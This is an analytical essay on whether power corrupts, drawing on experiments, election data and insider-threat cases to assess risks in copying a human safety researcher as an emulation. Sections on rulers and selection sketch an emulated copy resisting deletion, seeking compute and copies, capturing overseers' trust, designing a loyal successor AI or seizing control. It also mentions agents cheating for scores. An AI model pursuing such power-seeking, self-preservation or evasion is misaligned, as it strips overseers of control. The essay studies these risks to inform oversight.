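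The effect of power also varied with testosterone. Power increased selfishness in leaders with low testosterone, but more than twice as much in those with high testosterone. Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone in saliva but did not alter it, so something correlated with it could be responsible. The statistical evidence is also moderate (p < 0.05). If the finding is right, it matters for brain emulation, because an emulated brain has no glands and its builders would have to decide what hormone levels to simulate. They could choose levels that made the researcher safer, but the further these were from the original person's, the less the overseers could rely on what they knew about that person.

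### Principles, status and control

Another experiment bears on how a copy might come to excuse its own conduct. Rustichini and Villeval (2012), as described in Gwern's literature survey *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, asked people how to divide money fairly in three games, had them play the games for real a week later, and then asked again. Many people changed their view of fairness to fit what they had done. Those who changed it most had behaved more selfishly and had the stronger bargaining position. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that self-interest can feel like principle, but it doesn't show that evolution is the reason.

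The same survey describes five studies by Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) on hypocrisy. In one, powerful people condemned cheating more than powerless people did, but also cheated more. The effect reversed when people held power illegitimately, and they judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. A researcher selected by overseers from thousands of candidates for outstanding character would have good reason to feel that they deserved their power. Careful selection could therefore encourage the hypocrisy it is meant to prevent.

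People with power seem to behave worse when their status is low. Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status, New Study Shows* reports an experiment by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky, who gave students different roles in a business exercise. They reasoned that low status is unpleasant and threatening, and that power frees people to act on such feelings. An emulated researcher would be an unusually clear case of power without status, because they might direct the work of a thousand copies while other people could delete them at any time.

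*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* separates power over other people from control over one's own life, and attributes the antisocial effects to power over others. If that is correct, overseers could let a researcher decide what to work on, and when, without much risk to its character. Putting it in charge of others would be riskier, but running many copies on one problem requires someone to be in charge.

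### How well the findings have held up

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous study of power, but it is among the weakest, and no part of the case for safeguards should rest on it. Philip Zimbardo had young men play guards and prisoners, and he presented the guards' cruelty as proof that too much power can turn ordinary people into tyrants. Thibault Le Texier, who went through the archives for a 2019 article, argued that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and that the guards knew what results were wanted. If so, the experiment is better evidence about following instructions than about power. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that such a small group of young men could not represent the full range of human personality.

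A larger part of the literature relies on priming, in which experimenters ask people to remember or imagine having power and then observe their behavior. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes influential 2003 experiments by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, one of which had 66 participants. In this line of work, people who felt powerful were more likely to switch off an annoying fan. Bendahan and colleagues object that remembering power is not the same as having it, and that participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Gwern's survey adds that the samples are generally small and come from Western universities. For these reasons, experiments with real power and real money deserve much more weight.

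Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data, co-wrote some of the papers on power and morality, including the hypocrisy studies. Joris Lammers, the lead author of those studies, says that the committee investigating Stapel cleared all of his work on power, and that he collected the data himself or with co-authors other than Stapel. He says that one paper he wrote with Stapel, on racism in legal decisions, did contain false data. There is no particular reason to disbelieve Lammers, but he is not neutral. Even if the data are genuine, the results could still be wrong, and the finding about illegitimate power comes from only one of the five studies.

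Bendahan and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Paul Piff and others as evidence that high status makes people behave less ethically. Martin Korndörfer, Stefan Schmukle and Boris Egloff (2015) looked for this pattern in large surveys from several countries, some with over 30,000 respondents, and mostly found the opposite. People of higher social class gave a larger share of their income to charity and were more likely to volunteer. Class is not the same as power over others, so this doesn't refute the experiments on leaders, but it does show that a result that looked solid to psychologists can disappear or even reverse in larger samples outside the laboratory.

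The claim that power makes people somewhat more selfish on average will probably hold up, because the effect appears in experiments with random assignment and real payments. Claims about who resists power are less certain. DeCelles and colleagues found that moral identity mattered, while Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not reduce the effect. The studies looked at different traits and used different tasks, so both findings could be right. But overseers would need much better evidence before relying on a personality test.

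### Would a learned imitation respond in the same way?

These experiments all studied people. An accurate brain emulation would inherit whatever caused the results, whether that is weak inhibition, an existing trait or an evolved taste for power. It is less obvious what a learned imitation would inherit.

Yudkowsky thought that power would not corrupt a well-designed AI, because he regarded the tendency to be corrupted as a specific biological adaptation that would not appear in an AI's code by itself. He was even willing to let such an AI reason that the end justifies the means, which he would not allow himself to do.

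But he was writing about an AI designed from scratch. Developers train an imitation to reproduce human behaviour, including what people do when they have power. The training data would include many leaders' arguments that they needed emergency powers, even if their predecessors had not. A model could learn to act and argue like that without the brain circuits that produce this behaviour in humans. Whether it would do so when given real authority depends on how it generalises.

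A system could also seek power without enjoying it, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The research agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating had only a score to gain. An imitation might therefore misuse power even if it lacked the human weakness for it, and a test modelled on human corruption could check for the wrong signs.

### Small stakes and short experiments

Experiments can test whether power corrupts because the experimenter assigns power at random. Outside the laboratory, as Bendahan and colleagues note, people who are already corrupt may seek power, so the existence of corrupt officials does not prove that power corrupts. If leaders randomly given more followers behave worse than leaders given fewer, the cause must be the followers or something that comes with having them.

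The experiments have this advantage only because they are small in other respects. The leaders in the longer experiment earned $59 on average, and their worst option gained them $3 and cost each of three strangers $1.20. Many people who would choose that option would never betray a colleague or seize control of an institution. The leaders may have thought of it as a game about money, in which taking the larger payment was fair. High stakes would increase the temptation, but would also make it much harder to pretend that nothing serious was happening. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

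The participants also differed from the people overseers would copy. They were business students aged about 21, and the conduct of the younger ones deteriorated faster. An experienced researcher who had spent years worrying about the misuse of power might do better. But Bendahan and colleagues say there is scant evidence that ethics teaching improves decisions, and their own participants began to depart from what they thought a responsible leader should do only minutes after considering the question.

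The leaders played anonymously and faced no punishment, and Bendahan and colleagues suggest that future experiments should add a risk of detection. An emulated researcher would normally know that somebody might be watching, so the results apply most directly when it believed that nobody was watching or that nobody could understand what it was doing.

The largest gap in the experimental evidence is that the studies are short. One of the longer ones, described on the LSE blog, followed 108 managers and leaders for ten workdays and manipulated how they felt on five of those days. A researcher running at a thousandfold speed-up would live through those two weeks in about 20 minutes of calendar time. No experimenter has given a randomly chosen person great power for ten years, let alone the centuries that a copy might experience. Over such periods, a small effect could fade as the novelty wore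 off, level out, or build up until the person was unrecognisable. Results from 15 rounds of a game are consistent with all three. The rest of the evidence has to come from the records of people who gained power in the ordinary way, because only they have held great power for years, though they were not chosen at random.

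## What officials and rulers have done with power

Politicians may end up rich because office enriches them, or because politics attracts people who would have got rich anyway. Overseers need to know which, because copying a different sort of person could avoid only the second problem.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

An election decided by a few dozen votes assigns office almost at random, since bad weather could have reversed the result. Candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost should be alike on average, and all of them wanted the job. By contrast, a candidate who wins by 20 percentage points probably has more money, talent or support than the loser. If the narrow winners later turn out richer than the narrow losers, holding office is the likely reason.

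Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. Let Z be a candidate's margin, positive for winners and negative for losers, and let Y be an outcome such as later wealth. Then

effect of office = (average Y just above Z = 0) − (average Y just below Z = 0)

The method works if nothing except office changes abruptly at zero. Researchers can partly check this by looking for jumps in traits that office could not have changed, such as a candidate's year of birth. Even when the method works, it measures the effect of office on people who sought it. A researcher whom the overseers had to talk into the role might respond differently.

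Eggers and Hainmueller (2009), in *MPs for Sale?*, used the method to test whether a seat in the British Parliament made people richer. They looked up the official valuations of the estates of 427 candidates, 165 of them MPs, who had won or lost by fewer than 10,000 votes between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. Among Conservatives, narrow winners left about £546,000 in 2007 money and narrow losers about £298,000, a gain of 83% (95% confidence interval 8% to 212%). Among Labour candidates, winners left an estimated 18% less than losers, but the interval includes both large losses and moderate gains.

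The Conservatives' extra wealth seems to have come largely from legal outside work. Winning a seat more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company. Nigel Lawson, for example, resigned as Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1989. Four months later, while still an MP, he joined the board of Barclays Bank for about four times his parliamentary salary. Barclays' market value rose by nearly £90 million that afternoon.

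Eggers and Hainmueller suggest that Labour MPs did not profit because the trade unions that funded the party had enough control to stop them selling their services to anyone else. If so, the effect of holding office depended on who could hold the MP to account, which would be encouraging for overseers. But Labour and Conservative candidates also differed in class and occupation, and the sample is too small to separate these explanations. Even the Conservative gain is uncertain. When Eggers and Hainmueller added the candidates' backgrounds to the close-election estimate, the interval ran from a 7% loss to a 306% gain. Their second method, which matched winners with losers of similar age, education and occupation, supports the gain more strongly. It gave estimates of 136% and 155%, depending on how they averaged, and both intervals excluded zero.

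### Wealth in office

Estates show what politicians accumulated over a lifetime, but not when. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, could measure wealth before and after a single term, because candidates in Indian state elections have had to declare their families' assets and debts since 2003. A false declaration can lead to six months in prison. Fisman and colleagues compared winners and runners-up from the same 570 constituencies who both stood again at the next election. After allowing for starting wealth, the winners finished the term about 16.7% richer than the runners-up:

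16.7% ÷ 4.9 years ≈ 3.4% a year.

Restricting the comparison to close elections gave similar results. The Association for Democratic Reforms (ADR), which went to court to obtain the declarations, reports that Rikhil Bhavnani separately estimated an advantage of 4% to 6%.

Gains varied widely around these averages. In the close-election estimates, winners in four states with a reputation for corruption gained about 10% a year over runners-up, while winners elsewhere had no detectable gain. Ministers' wealth grew over 12% a year faster than that of other winners, although their official pay was only slightly higher. Ministers may be unusually able people who would have prospered in any job, so Fisman and colleagues compared them with former ministers, which reduced the advantage to about 6% a year. They estimated the gain from office at roughly $20,000 a year for winners in general and $74,000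 for ministers, when an ordinary legislator's salary was under $2,000. These estimates rely on the wealth politicians chose to declare, so the true gains could be larger.

Two elections in the state of Bihar in 2005 help to separate the effect of using power from the effect of winning an election. In February, voters elected an assembly in which nobody could form a government, so the state held new elections that autumn. The February winners had little opportunity to use power in between, and in close contests their wealth grew no faster than that of the candidates they had beaten. Over the next term, candidates who had lost in February and won in the autumn increased their wealth by about 29% a year, compared with 16% for those who had won and then lost. The first comparison covers only a few months, which is a short time in which to get rich, and the second includes only 51 people. Still,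 the pattern is what one would expect if the gains came from using power.

The Indian figures also provide some evidence about the effect of time in power, which the laboratory experiments could not. First-time winners did no better than runners-up, but for politicians who had already served a term, winning again was worth over 12% a year. That is consistent with slow corruption, but experienced politicians may simply know better how to profit from office, without having become greedier. Part of the gap also arises because experienced politicians who lost their seats did badly afterwards. In an overseer, greater knowledge would be almost as worrying as corruption. After several subjective years in the same position, an emulated researcher would know its surroundings far better, and would have more opportunities to misuse its power even if its character had not changed.

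Officials also use power for organisations they care about. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* reports that when a director of a Russian firm won a seat in a regional legislature, the firm's revenue rose by 60% and its profitability by 15% over the term, apparently because the firm gained access to bureaucrats. Even if an emulated researcher had no use for money, it might steer computing time or its overseers' attention toward its own research programme.

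### Presidents at the end of their terms

Enriching yourself in office is a long way from refusing to leave it. Presidents have to make that choice when they reach a term limit, and many of them have more power and fewer checks than any legislator. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, surveyed every country that had limited its presidents' terms at any point after 2000. They identified 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms had expired by August 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their terms tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, so the share of presidents who reached the limit and then overstayed was about

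1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 22%.

None of them simply ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues explain that a term limit is a very clear rule. Anyone who can count can see when a president has broken it, so an open violation gives opponents something to rally around. The Chinese government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech without bothering to amend it, but it did amend the constitution so that Xi Jinping could serve more than ten years. Presidents who wanted to stay changed the rule, had it reinterpreted or found a way around it:

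| Method | What the president did | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changed or removed the limit | About 60% of the time |
| New constitution | Claimed that earlier terms no longer counted | Every time |
| Courts | Had judges interpret the limit away | All but once |
| Delayed election | Cited political instability | About two-thirds of the time |
| Controlled successor | Kept governing through someone else | About a third of the time |

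Presidents who tried to stay in office most often tried to amend the constitution, and some used more than one method. When an amendment failed, public resistance was usually the cause. In Paraguay and Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the legislature. Courts did much less to stop presidents. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only one to halt an attempt, though Niger's also tried. In 30% of the cases where the president stayed, the courts helped him.

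This matters for emulated researchers because many safeguards resemble courts more than crowds. A committee can formally say no, but it may come to depend on the person it is supposed to restrain. Presidents can appoint judges and so gain influence over courts without openly breaking a rule. An emulated researcher couldn't appoint its overseers, but it might become the only source of technical advice they trusted. If it then asked for a longer run, more copies or access to another system, the overseers might approve every request through the proper procedure.

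Ruling through a successor may work much better for an emulated researcher than it did for presidents. Vladimir Putin did it with Dmitry Medvedev, but most presidents who tried it failed, presumably in part because successors have their own ambitions. An emulated researcher who designs the next AI system could try to make it loyal, which is a reason to expect emulated researchers to be more dangerous than the record of presidents suggests.

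### Leaders who gave up power

About two-thirds of the presidents who reached their term limit made no attempt to stay in office. Some of them no doubt wanted to leave, or thought they should. Others may have wanted to stay but judged that they would fail. The survey can't show how many were in each group, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how many people can be trusted with power.

Leaders who gave up power when they could probably have kept it are more informative than those who had to leave. George Washington resigned as commander of the American army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, although the Constitution did not yet set a limit. Nelson Mandela left South Africa's presidency in 1999 after one term, though he could have sought another. The Roman emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305 and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast.

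Washington, Mandela and Diocletian were all admired, or at least respected, and had somewhere comfortable to retire to. They also expected the government to continue without them. Leaving office made Washington and Mandela more famous, so they kept their standing when they gave up power. Age or health may have mattered too, since Washington was 65, Mandela was 80 and Diocletian had been seriously ill. But three famous cases can't establish what makes leaders leave, and many old, respected rulers who could have retired comfortably stayed in power until they died.

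Mexico is a better test because its record doesn't depend on one exceptional person. From 1938 to 2000, eleven successive presidents came from the same party, the PRI, which critics accused of buying votes and controlling the media. The constitution allowed each president a single term, and each left when it ended. It seems unlikely that all eleven were unusually selfless. Versteeg and colleagues point out that term limits can make even an authoritarian government more stable, because ambitious politicians who expect a turn have less reason to plot a coup. A Mexican president who tried to stay would have taken that turn from everyone waiting for it. If he left, his party remained in charge, which presumably made leaving safer.

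People may also give up power more readily when they can return to it. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that forces them out only temporarily, and that the gap lets other political forces grow stronger. Putin's return to the presidency after Medvedev's term shows the weakness of this arrangement, since a president who obeys the limit may not have given up much. An emulated researcher might likewise accept a pause with a promise of restart, which resembles a temporary exit, more readily than deletion, which resembles a lifetime ban. But a paused researcher couldn't govern through a friend in the meantime unless it had already arranged for another system or copy to act for it.

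### Is a copied researcher like a ruler?

People with great power and few checks often use it for themselves and try to keep it. The argument that a copied researcher in a similar position would do the same assumes that the causes of rulers' behaviour would also affect the copy. Some of those causes lie in the sort of people who become rulers, and some in their situation.

Rulers are not typical people. They wanted power, competed for it for years and beat their rivals, and winning may have required a readiness to deceive people or make promises they couldn't keep. Some may also stay in politics for reasons they would rather hide. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that the share of Indian incumbents leaving politics rose by 13 percentage points after disclosure rules took effect. A researcher chosen for good character would not have gone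 through this competition, so there is some reason to expect the researcher's emulated copy to behave better.

It is unclear how much better a reluctant person would handle power. The close elections suggest that office has an effect of its own, since the losers were just as keen to win, but they don't show how office affects people who never wanted it. In the laboratory experiments, people who hadn't sought power also became more selfish when given it, although the stakes were only a few dollars. Neither kind of evidence covers a reluctant person with enormous power, which is what the overseers would be trying to create. They might also fail to find one, since anyone who is copied must first agree to it.

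Rivals restrain rulers, because an opposition can expose what a president is doing and organize protests. But they also give rulers a reason to cling to office, for fear of what an opponent would do with it. An emulated researcher would be largely free of the restraint, because the public couldn't follow its work and even its overseers might be too slow to react. It might well share the fear, though, since a safety researcher could regard a careless AI developer much as a president regards a dangerous opponent. It therefore looks more dangerous than a ruler who faces an effective opposition.

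A ruler also depends on other people, any of whom can refuse. Presidents who want to stay in office need legislators to pass an amendment or judges to approve one, and soldiers to obey them if crowds protest. An emulated researcher that directed a thousand like-minded copies would need far fewer people to agree with it, though it would still need the overseers to supply hardware and electricity.

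Fear of reprisal can keep rulers in office long after they have stopped enjoying power. A president who leaves office may face prosecution, exile or death, and so may the president's family. Diocletian lived safely in his palace after abdicating, but a later emperor had Diocletian's wife and daughter killed. An emulated researcher would not face prison, but its overseers could delete it even if it had done nothing wrong. Whether it regarded deletion as death would depend on the person copied. Some people would be content to know that a saved state survived, while others would see the end of a run as their own end, particularly if the run had lasted for decades of subjective time. An emulation of someone in the second group could have a stronger motive to hold on to power than a ruler does, because a retired president at least has a chance of being left alone.

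Rulers' bodies, families and wealth give them further reasons to misuse power. Much of what the Indian and British politicians gained would be useless to an emulated researcher, which can't live in a house or sit on a board for the salary, so ordinary bribery should tempt it less. It might want computing time, more copies of itself or a guarantee against deletion. Overseers should find these desires more worrying because each of these things is also a form of power, whereas owning land does not in itself make a corrupt legislator harder to vote out.

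A brain emulation would remember its family. Since the mapping methods that work require a dead brain, the family would be bereaved, and the emulation might want to provide for them or fear for their safety. Outsiders could exploit this, for example by threatening a child. But family also restrains people, who may behave decently because they would be ashamed to explain themselves at home. Speed would weaken that restraint. For a researcher running a thousand times faster than its daughter, a ten-minute telephone call would last a week. After a few calendar months, it would have gone longer without an ordinary conversation with her than she had been alive. A learned imitation might express the same affection without any attachment that could restrain it or make it vulnerable.

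Aging and death limit how long any ruler can hold power, and failing health may persuade some to leave sooner. An emulated researcher would have no body to age, so its working life would end only when somebody ended it or the hardware failed.

The comparison with rulers applies much more directly to the overseers. They would be living people with careers, families and rivals, and some of them would have competed for the position. They would also control the copies. A president who wants to stay past the end of a term has to persuade other people to help, but an overseer who wanted to keep control could put the copies to work on it. Whether loyal copies would help would depend on whom they were loyal to.

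## Choosing whom to copy

Overseers who copy the wrong person can't undo the mistake by starting another run. They therefore have good reason to choose slowly, while the candidate is still an ordinary human whose past they can examine and whose colleagues they can ask.

### Who would volunteer

A candidate has to consent and know enough about AI safety for the copies to be useful. Because brain mapping still requires a dead brain, candidates for emulation would also have to be already dying or prepared to die for the project. A learned imitation needs long records of a person's behaviour, which favours researchers who write a lot. These requirements might leave the overseers with a few hundred candidates.

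Even within that group, the people who volunteered would not be typical. Economists have measured this kind of bias among students who want government jobs, and found that it can favor either dishonest or honest people. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to prefer the public sector. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that in Denmark the more honest students preferred it.

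Both teams used dice to measure cheating. An experimenter can see when someone reports more high rolls than chance would likely produce, though not prove that the person lied about any one roll. In Bangalore, 669 final-year college students each rolled a die 42 times and reported the numbers, earning more for higher ones. About 34% reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest people would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, according to Hanna and Wang, and so were students who showed less concern for others in a separate task.

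The Danish version took place online, with 862 students of law, economics and political science. They thought of a number, watched a die roll on the screen, and only then reported what their guess had been. Each correct guess earned them about 33 cents, and they had 40 tries. An honest student guesses right one time in six. If a student lies in a share θ of the rounds, and claims a win whenever lying, then on average

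share of wins = 1/6 + (5/6) × θ, which gives θ = (6/5) × (share of wins − 1/6).

A student who claimed 20 wins out of 40 would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

Hanna and Wang offer a simple model of who applies. A student prefers a government job if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

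where k is the government wage and f(A) is what a private employer would pay for the student's ability, A. Everything else that the government job is worth to the student goes into g. It rises with P, the student's satisfaction in serving the public, and with C, the student's willingness to cheat, because cheats can add bribes to their wages. Danish officials have few bribes to collect, and private employers pay better. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students cared more about pay, while students who gave more to charity cheated less and were keener on public service. Faced with a range of hypothetical wages, more of the dishonest students chose the public sector as its pay went up.

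*Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* (Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues) also fits this explanation. It compared 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found that they cheated more in countries with more corruption. But ten countries is a very small sample, and a general tolerance of cheating could produce both the corrupt officials and the dishonest prospective employees.

What a job offers seems to affect who wants it. A salary would mean little to an emulated researcher, but the position comes with influence, a form of survival after death, and perhaps centuries in which to think. Influence would attract the wrong people, as bribes do in India, because it appeals most to those who would misuse it. The overseers could try to make the position less attractive by promising short runs, no public recognition and no say in policy. Some ambitious people would then lose interest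 before anyone had to detect their ambition. These terms would also put off some good candidates, but the overseers need very few.

Those choosing whom to copy should be more careful about encouraging people who volunteer out of concern for others. Such people are the right ones to hire in a tax office, where the main danger is theft, but as copies they may be the most likely to attempt a takeover in the sincere belief that it would help others.

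The bias among volunteers may matter less than the differences between individuals. In Denmark the two groups' cheat rates differed by 10 percentage points, but the standard deviation across all students was 39 points, so the groups overlapped heavily. Between 14% and 17% of the students hardly cheated, and between 17% and 23% cheated almost every time. Telling these people apart accurately would help the overseers far more than starting with a slightly better pool. But the position might attract power-seekers much more strongly than a ministry attracts cheats, and then the pool would matter more than it did in Copenhagen.

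### What to look for

Honesty is an obvious requirement, although even honest leaders behaved worse as they gained power in the experiment described earlier. Loyalty is another, but it gives little protection against people who do terrible things for a cause they believe is good. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a case relevant to selecting safety researchers.

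In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. As the National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* recounts, the FBI concluded in July 2008 that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for many years at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. He died before any trial, so no court has tested that conclusion, but Bunn and Sagan think it fits the evidence best. They doubt that Ivins meant to kill or sicken anyone, since he could have caused far more deaths, and they report that his main motive is believed to have been to renew national interest in the threat of anthrax. He also stood to gain funding, patent fees and the respect of his colleagues.

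If this account is right, Ivins spent his career defending people against a danger, thought the country was neglecting it, and arranged a demonstration. A copied safety researcher who believed that governments were ignoring the danger of advanced AI might similarly decide that a small disaster now would prevent a much larger one later. The researcher might also enjoy being proved right, and might not know how much that had influenced the decision.

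The overseers should find out how candidates have behaved when nobody listened to them. Many safety researchers have been in that position. Some will have published their objections, lost the argument and gone on working with the people who overruled them. Others may have exaggerated a result or leaked a document because they thought the stakes justified it. These episodes involve far less power than a copy would have, but they show how someone behaves when convinced that other people are making a dangerous mistake.

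Overseers would also want a candidate with sound judgement, including a realistic view of their own abilities. A demanding selection process could distort the winner's self-assessment.

### Drawing lots among the finalists

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, argue that winning a competition reinforces overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional and makes them more willing to abuse power. They propose a partial lottery, in which selectors choose several good candidates on merit and then draw one at random, so the winner knows that luck played a part.

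They tested the idea on 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. Each student took a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became the leader. In another third, the experimenters drew the leader at random from the top three, and in the rest they drew from all six. Each leader then played a version of the money-dividing game that Bendahan and colleagues had used, this time with five followers. The default gave the leader 220 units and each follower 190. One selfish option gave the leader 270 and each follower 130, and the other gave the leader 370 and each follower 10.

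Berger and colleagues counted leaders as overconfident if they overestimated their own quiz scores. They list how many of these leaders chose selfishly under each method. The figures for the other leaders follow from the overall rates implied by the paper's regression.

| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | Selfish choices by other leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 |
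| Draw among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 |
| Draw among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 |

Among overconfident leaders, the partial lottery cut selfish choices from 39% to 12%. A follow-up experiment makes it unlikely that the top scorers were taking what everyone thought they had earned. The experimenters told each of 168 other students about just one of the three methods, and how well leaders and followers had scored under it. Only 7% of the students who heard about the top scorers thought a selfish split was appropriate.

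But the other leaders behaved worse after a partial lottery, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Adding up each row gives 15 selfish leaders out of 48 with competition and 13 out of 48 with the partial lottery, a difference that could easily be chance. Berger and colleagues had predicted the result for overconfident leaders, and they leave the behaviour of the rest to future research. The worse behaviour of the others should worry anyone who wants to use a lottery, because the evidence for it comes from the same experiment as the evidence that lotteries restrain the overconfident. Perhaps modest people who win a draw feel less responsible for living up to the position, but the experiment can't show whether that is why.

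A lottery therefore makes most sense if the finalists are overconfident, as people who think they should be copied to save the world may well be. It also tends to select someone less able. Top scorers answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, compared with about three and a half more for leaders drawn from the top three. The loss of ability would be small if the overseers had several finalists of similar quality.

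The draw's effect on a copy might last, because the memory of it would be part of the saved state. The copy would start every run knowing that someone else could easily have been in its place. But it would also remember beating hundreds of people to reach the draw. Nobody knows which memory would matter more after ten subjective years in charge of a research programme, and the students in Zurich held their positions for less than an hour.

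Lotteries were used earlier to make appointments harder to rig, which doesn't depend on the winner's psychology. In the seventeenth century, powerful families interfered so much in appointments at the University of Basel that a law of 1718 introduced a lottery. If more than three candidates qualified, the professors were divided by lot into three panels, each panel chose one candidate in a secret vote, and another draw decided among the three. Anyone who wanted to fix the result had to influence all three panels without knowing in advance who would sit on them. The same procedure would make it harder for a government or company to get its own loyal researcher copied.

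### How well screening predicts misconduct

Before drawing lots, the overseers need a list of people they would trust. Asking candidates about their values is the easiest way to make one, and probably the worst. Hanna and Wang gave their dice task to 165 Indian government nurses. Hanna and another colleague had randomly checked the nurses' attendance over two years for a separate study. Nurses with above-median dice scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Answers to direct questions about bribery and success at work predicted neither absence nor cheating with the dice. The dice task probably did better because it didn't look like a test of honesty.

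That advantage would disappear with safety researchers. Many of them read about experiments of this kind, and some design tests to catch AI systems that behave badly when they appear to be unobserved. A candidate who recognised the dice task would report their rolls honestly.

Employers have used written integrity tests for decades. These ask about past misconduct and attitudes to it, or measure related personality traits. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, combined 104 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when the information came from employers' records. Earlier meta-analyses had given more favourable results, but they relied heavily on unpublished figures from companies that sell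 the tests.

A correlation can be turned into a more practical number. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve with correlation r, then for two randomly chosen people

chance that the better scorer behaves better = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This comes to 64% for a correlation of 0.42 and 55% for 0.15, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. The 55% is probably too low because employers' records miss a lot of misconduct, and the 64% is probably too high because people who admit to bad behaviour on a test also tend to admit to it in a survey. Both figures also concern misconduct like theft and absence in ordinary jobs, and a researcher who avoids these might still take over a laboratory.

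References from colleagues can also be valuable, particularly from people who once worked under the candidate, but employers don't always write them candidly. Bunn and Sagan report that American military officers use the phrase "packaged for export" for giving poor performers good reviews so that another command will take them.

Organisations with a lot to lose combine several of these methods, but dangerous people still get through. Aldrich Ames, who spied on the CIA from within, passed polygraph tests. Robert Hanssen was a senior FBI analyst until his arrest and conviction for espionage in 2001. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Sharif Mobley had unescorted access to five American nuclear power plants before his arrest in Yemen in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. Two of Indira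 Gandhi's bodyguards, one of them a personal favourite, assassinated her in 1984. A guard who had worked with the family for seven years killed Ahmed Wali Karzai, the Afghan president's brother, in 2011.

Screening missed all these people, but Bunn and Sagan picked the cases because they were failures, so the cases can't show how often screening fails. Their guide also cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of cases. Hindsight distorts this figure. We can't judge whether such behaviour is a useful warning without knowing how many harmless employees also worried their colleagues, and most workplaces probably have many.

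The cases do show that some people become dangerous only after they start the job, so an initial check can't catch them. Removals from the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons and then keeps reviewing them, are further evidence of this. According to figures the physician Herbert Abrams published in 1991, the military removed roughly 4% to 5% of these people a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, all of whom had passed the original screening. The grounds included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence and poor health, so perhaps few of them were disloyal. A copy can't abuse alcohol unless someone simulates it, but it can become exhausted or bitter, and an assessment of the original person could go out of date within days of calendar time.

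Outsiders can also turn a trustworthy person into a threat. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland held the families of two bank managers hostage and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. A court later acquitted one of the managers of taking part willingly. Assessing the managers' character would not have prevented the robbery, since most decent people would do the same to save their families.

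### Rare spies and common weaknesses

A test can be quite accurate and still be nearly useless if the people it is meant to find are rare. The US National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* gives the example of a group of laboratories with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious reading than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. That accuracy is a generous assumption, because the Council's committee thought that polygraphs were less accurate in general screening than in investigations of a particular incident.

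The laboratories still have to decide how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails. With a low threshold, the test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,598 loyal employees fail as well. Only 1 in about 200 of those who fail is a spy:

8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%.

With a high threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the spies pass. The laboratories can either put a sixth of their staff under suspicion or miss most of the spies.

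Choosing someone to copy is a different problem in two respects. The pool is much smaller, and the weakness that the overseers are looking for may be much more common than spying. If only 1 candidate in 1,000 were dangerous, a pool of 200 would most likely contain nobody dangerous at all, and the low threshold would reject about 32 people for nothing. But about 22% of the presidents who reached a term limit overstayed it, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 looks far too hopeful for people with great power. Suppose instead that 20 of the 200 candidates would misuse the position. This 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The same test would then give these results:

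| Pool | Threshold | Dangerous people who fail | Harmless people who fail | Dangerous people who pass | Harmless people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | Low | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| 10,000 employees, 10 spies | High | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |
| 200 candidates, 20 dangerous | Low | 16 | 29 | 4 | 151 |
| 200 candidates, 20 dangerous | High | 4 | 1 | 16 | 179 |

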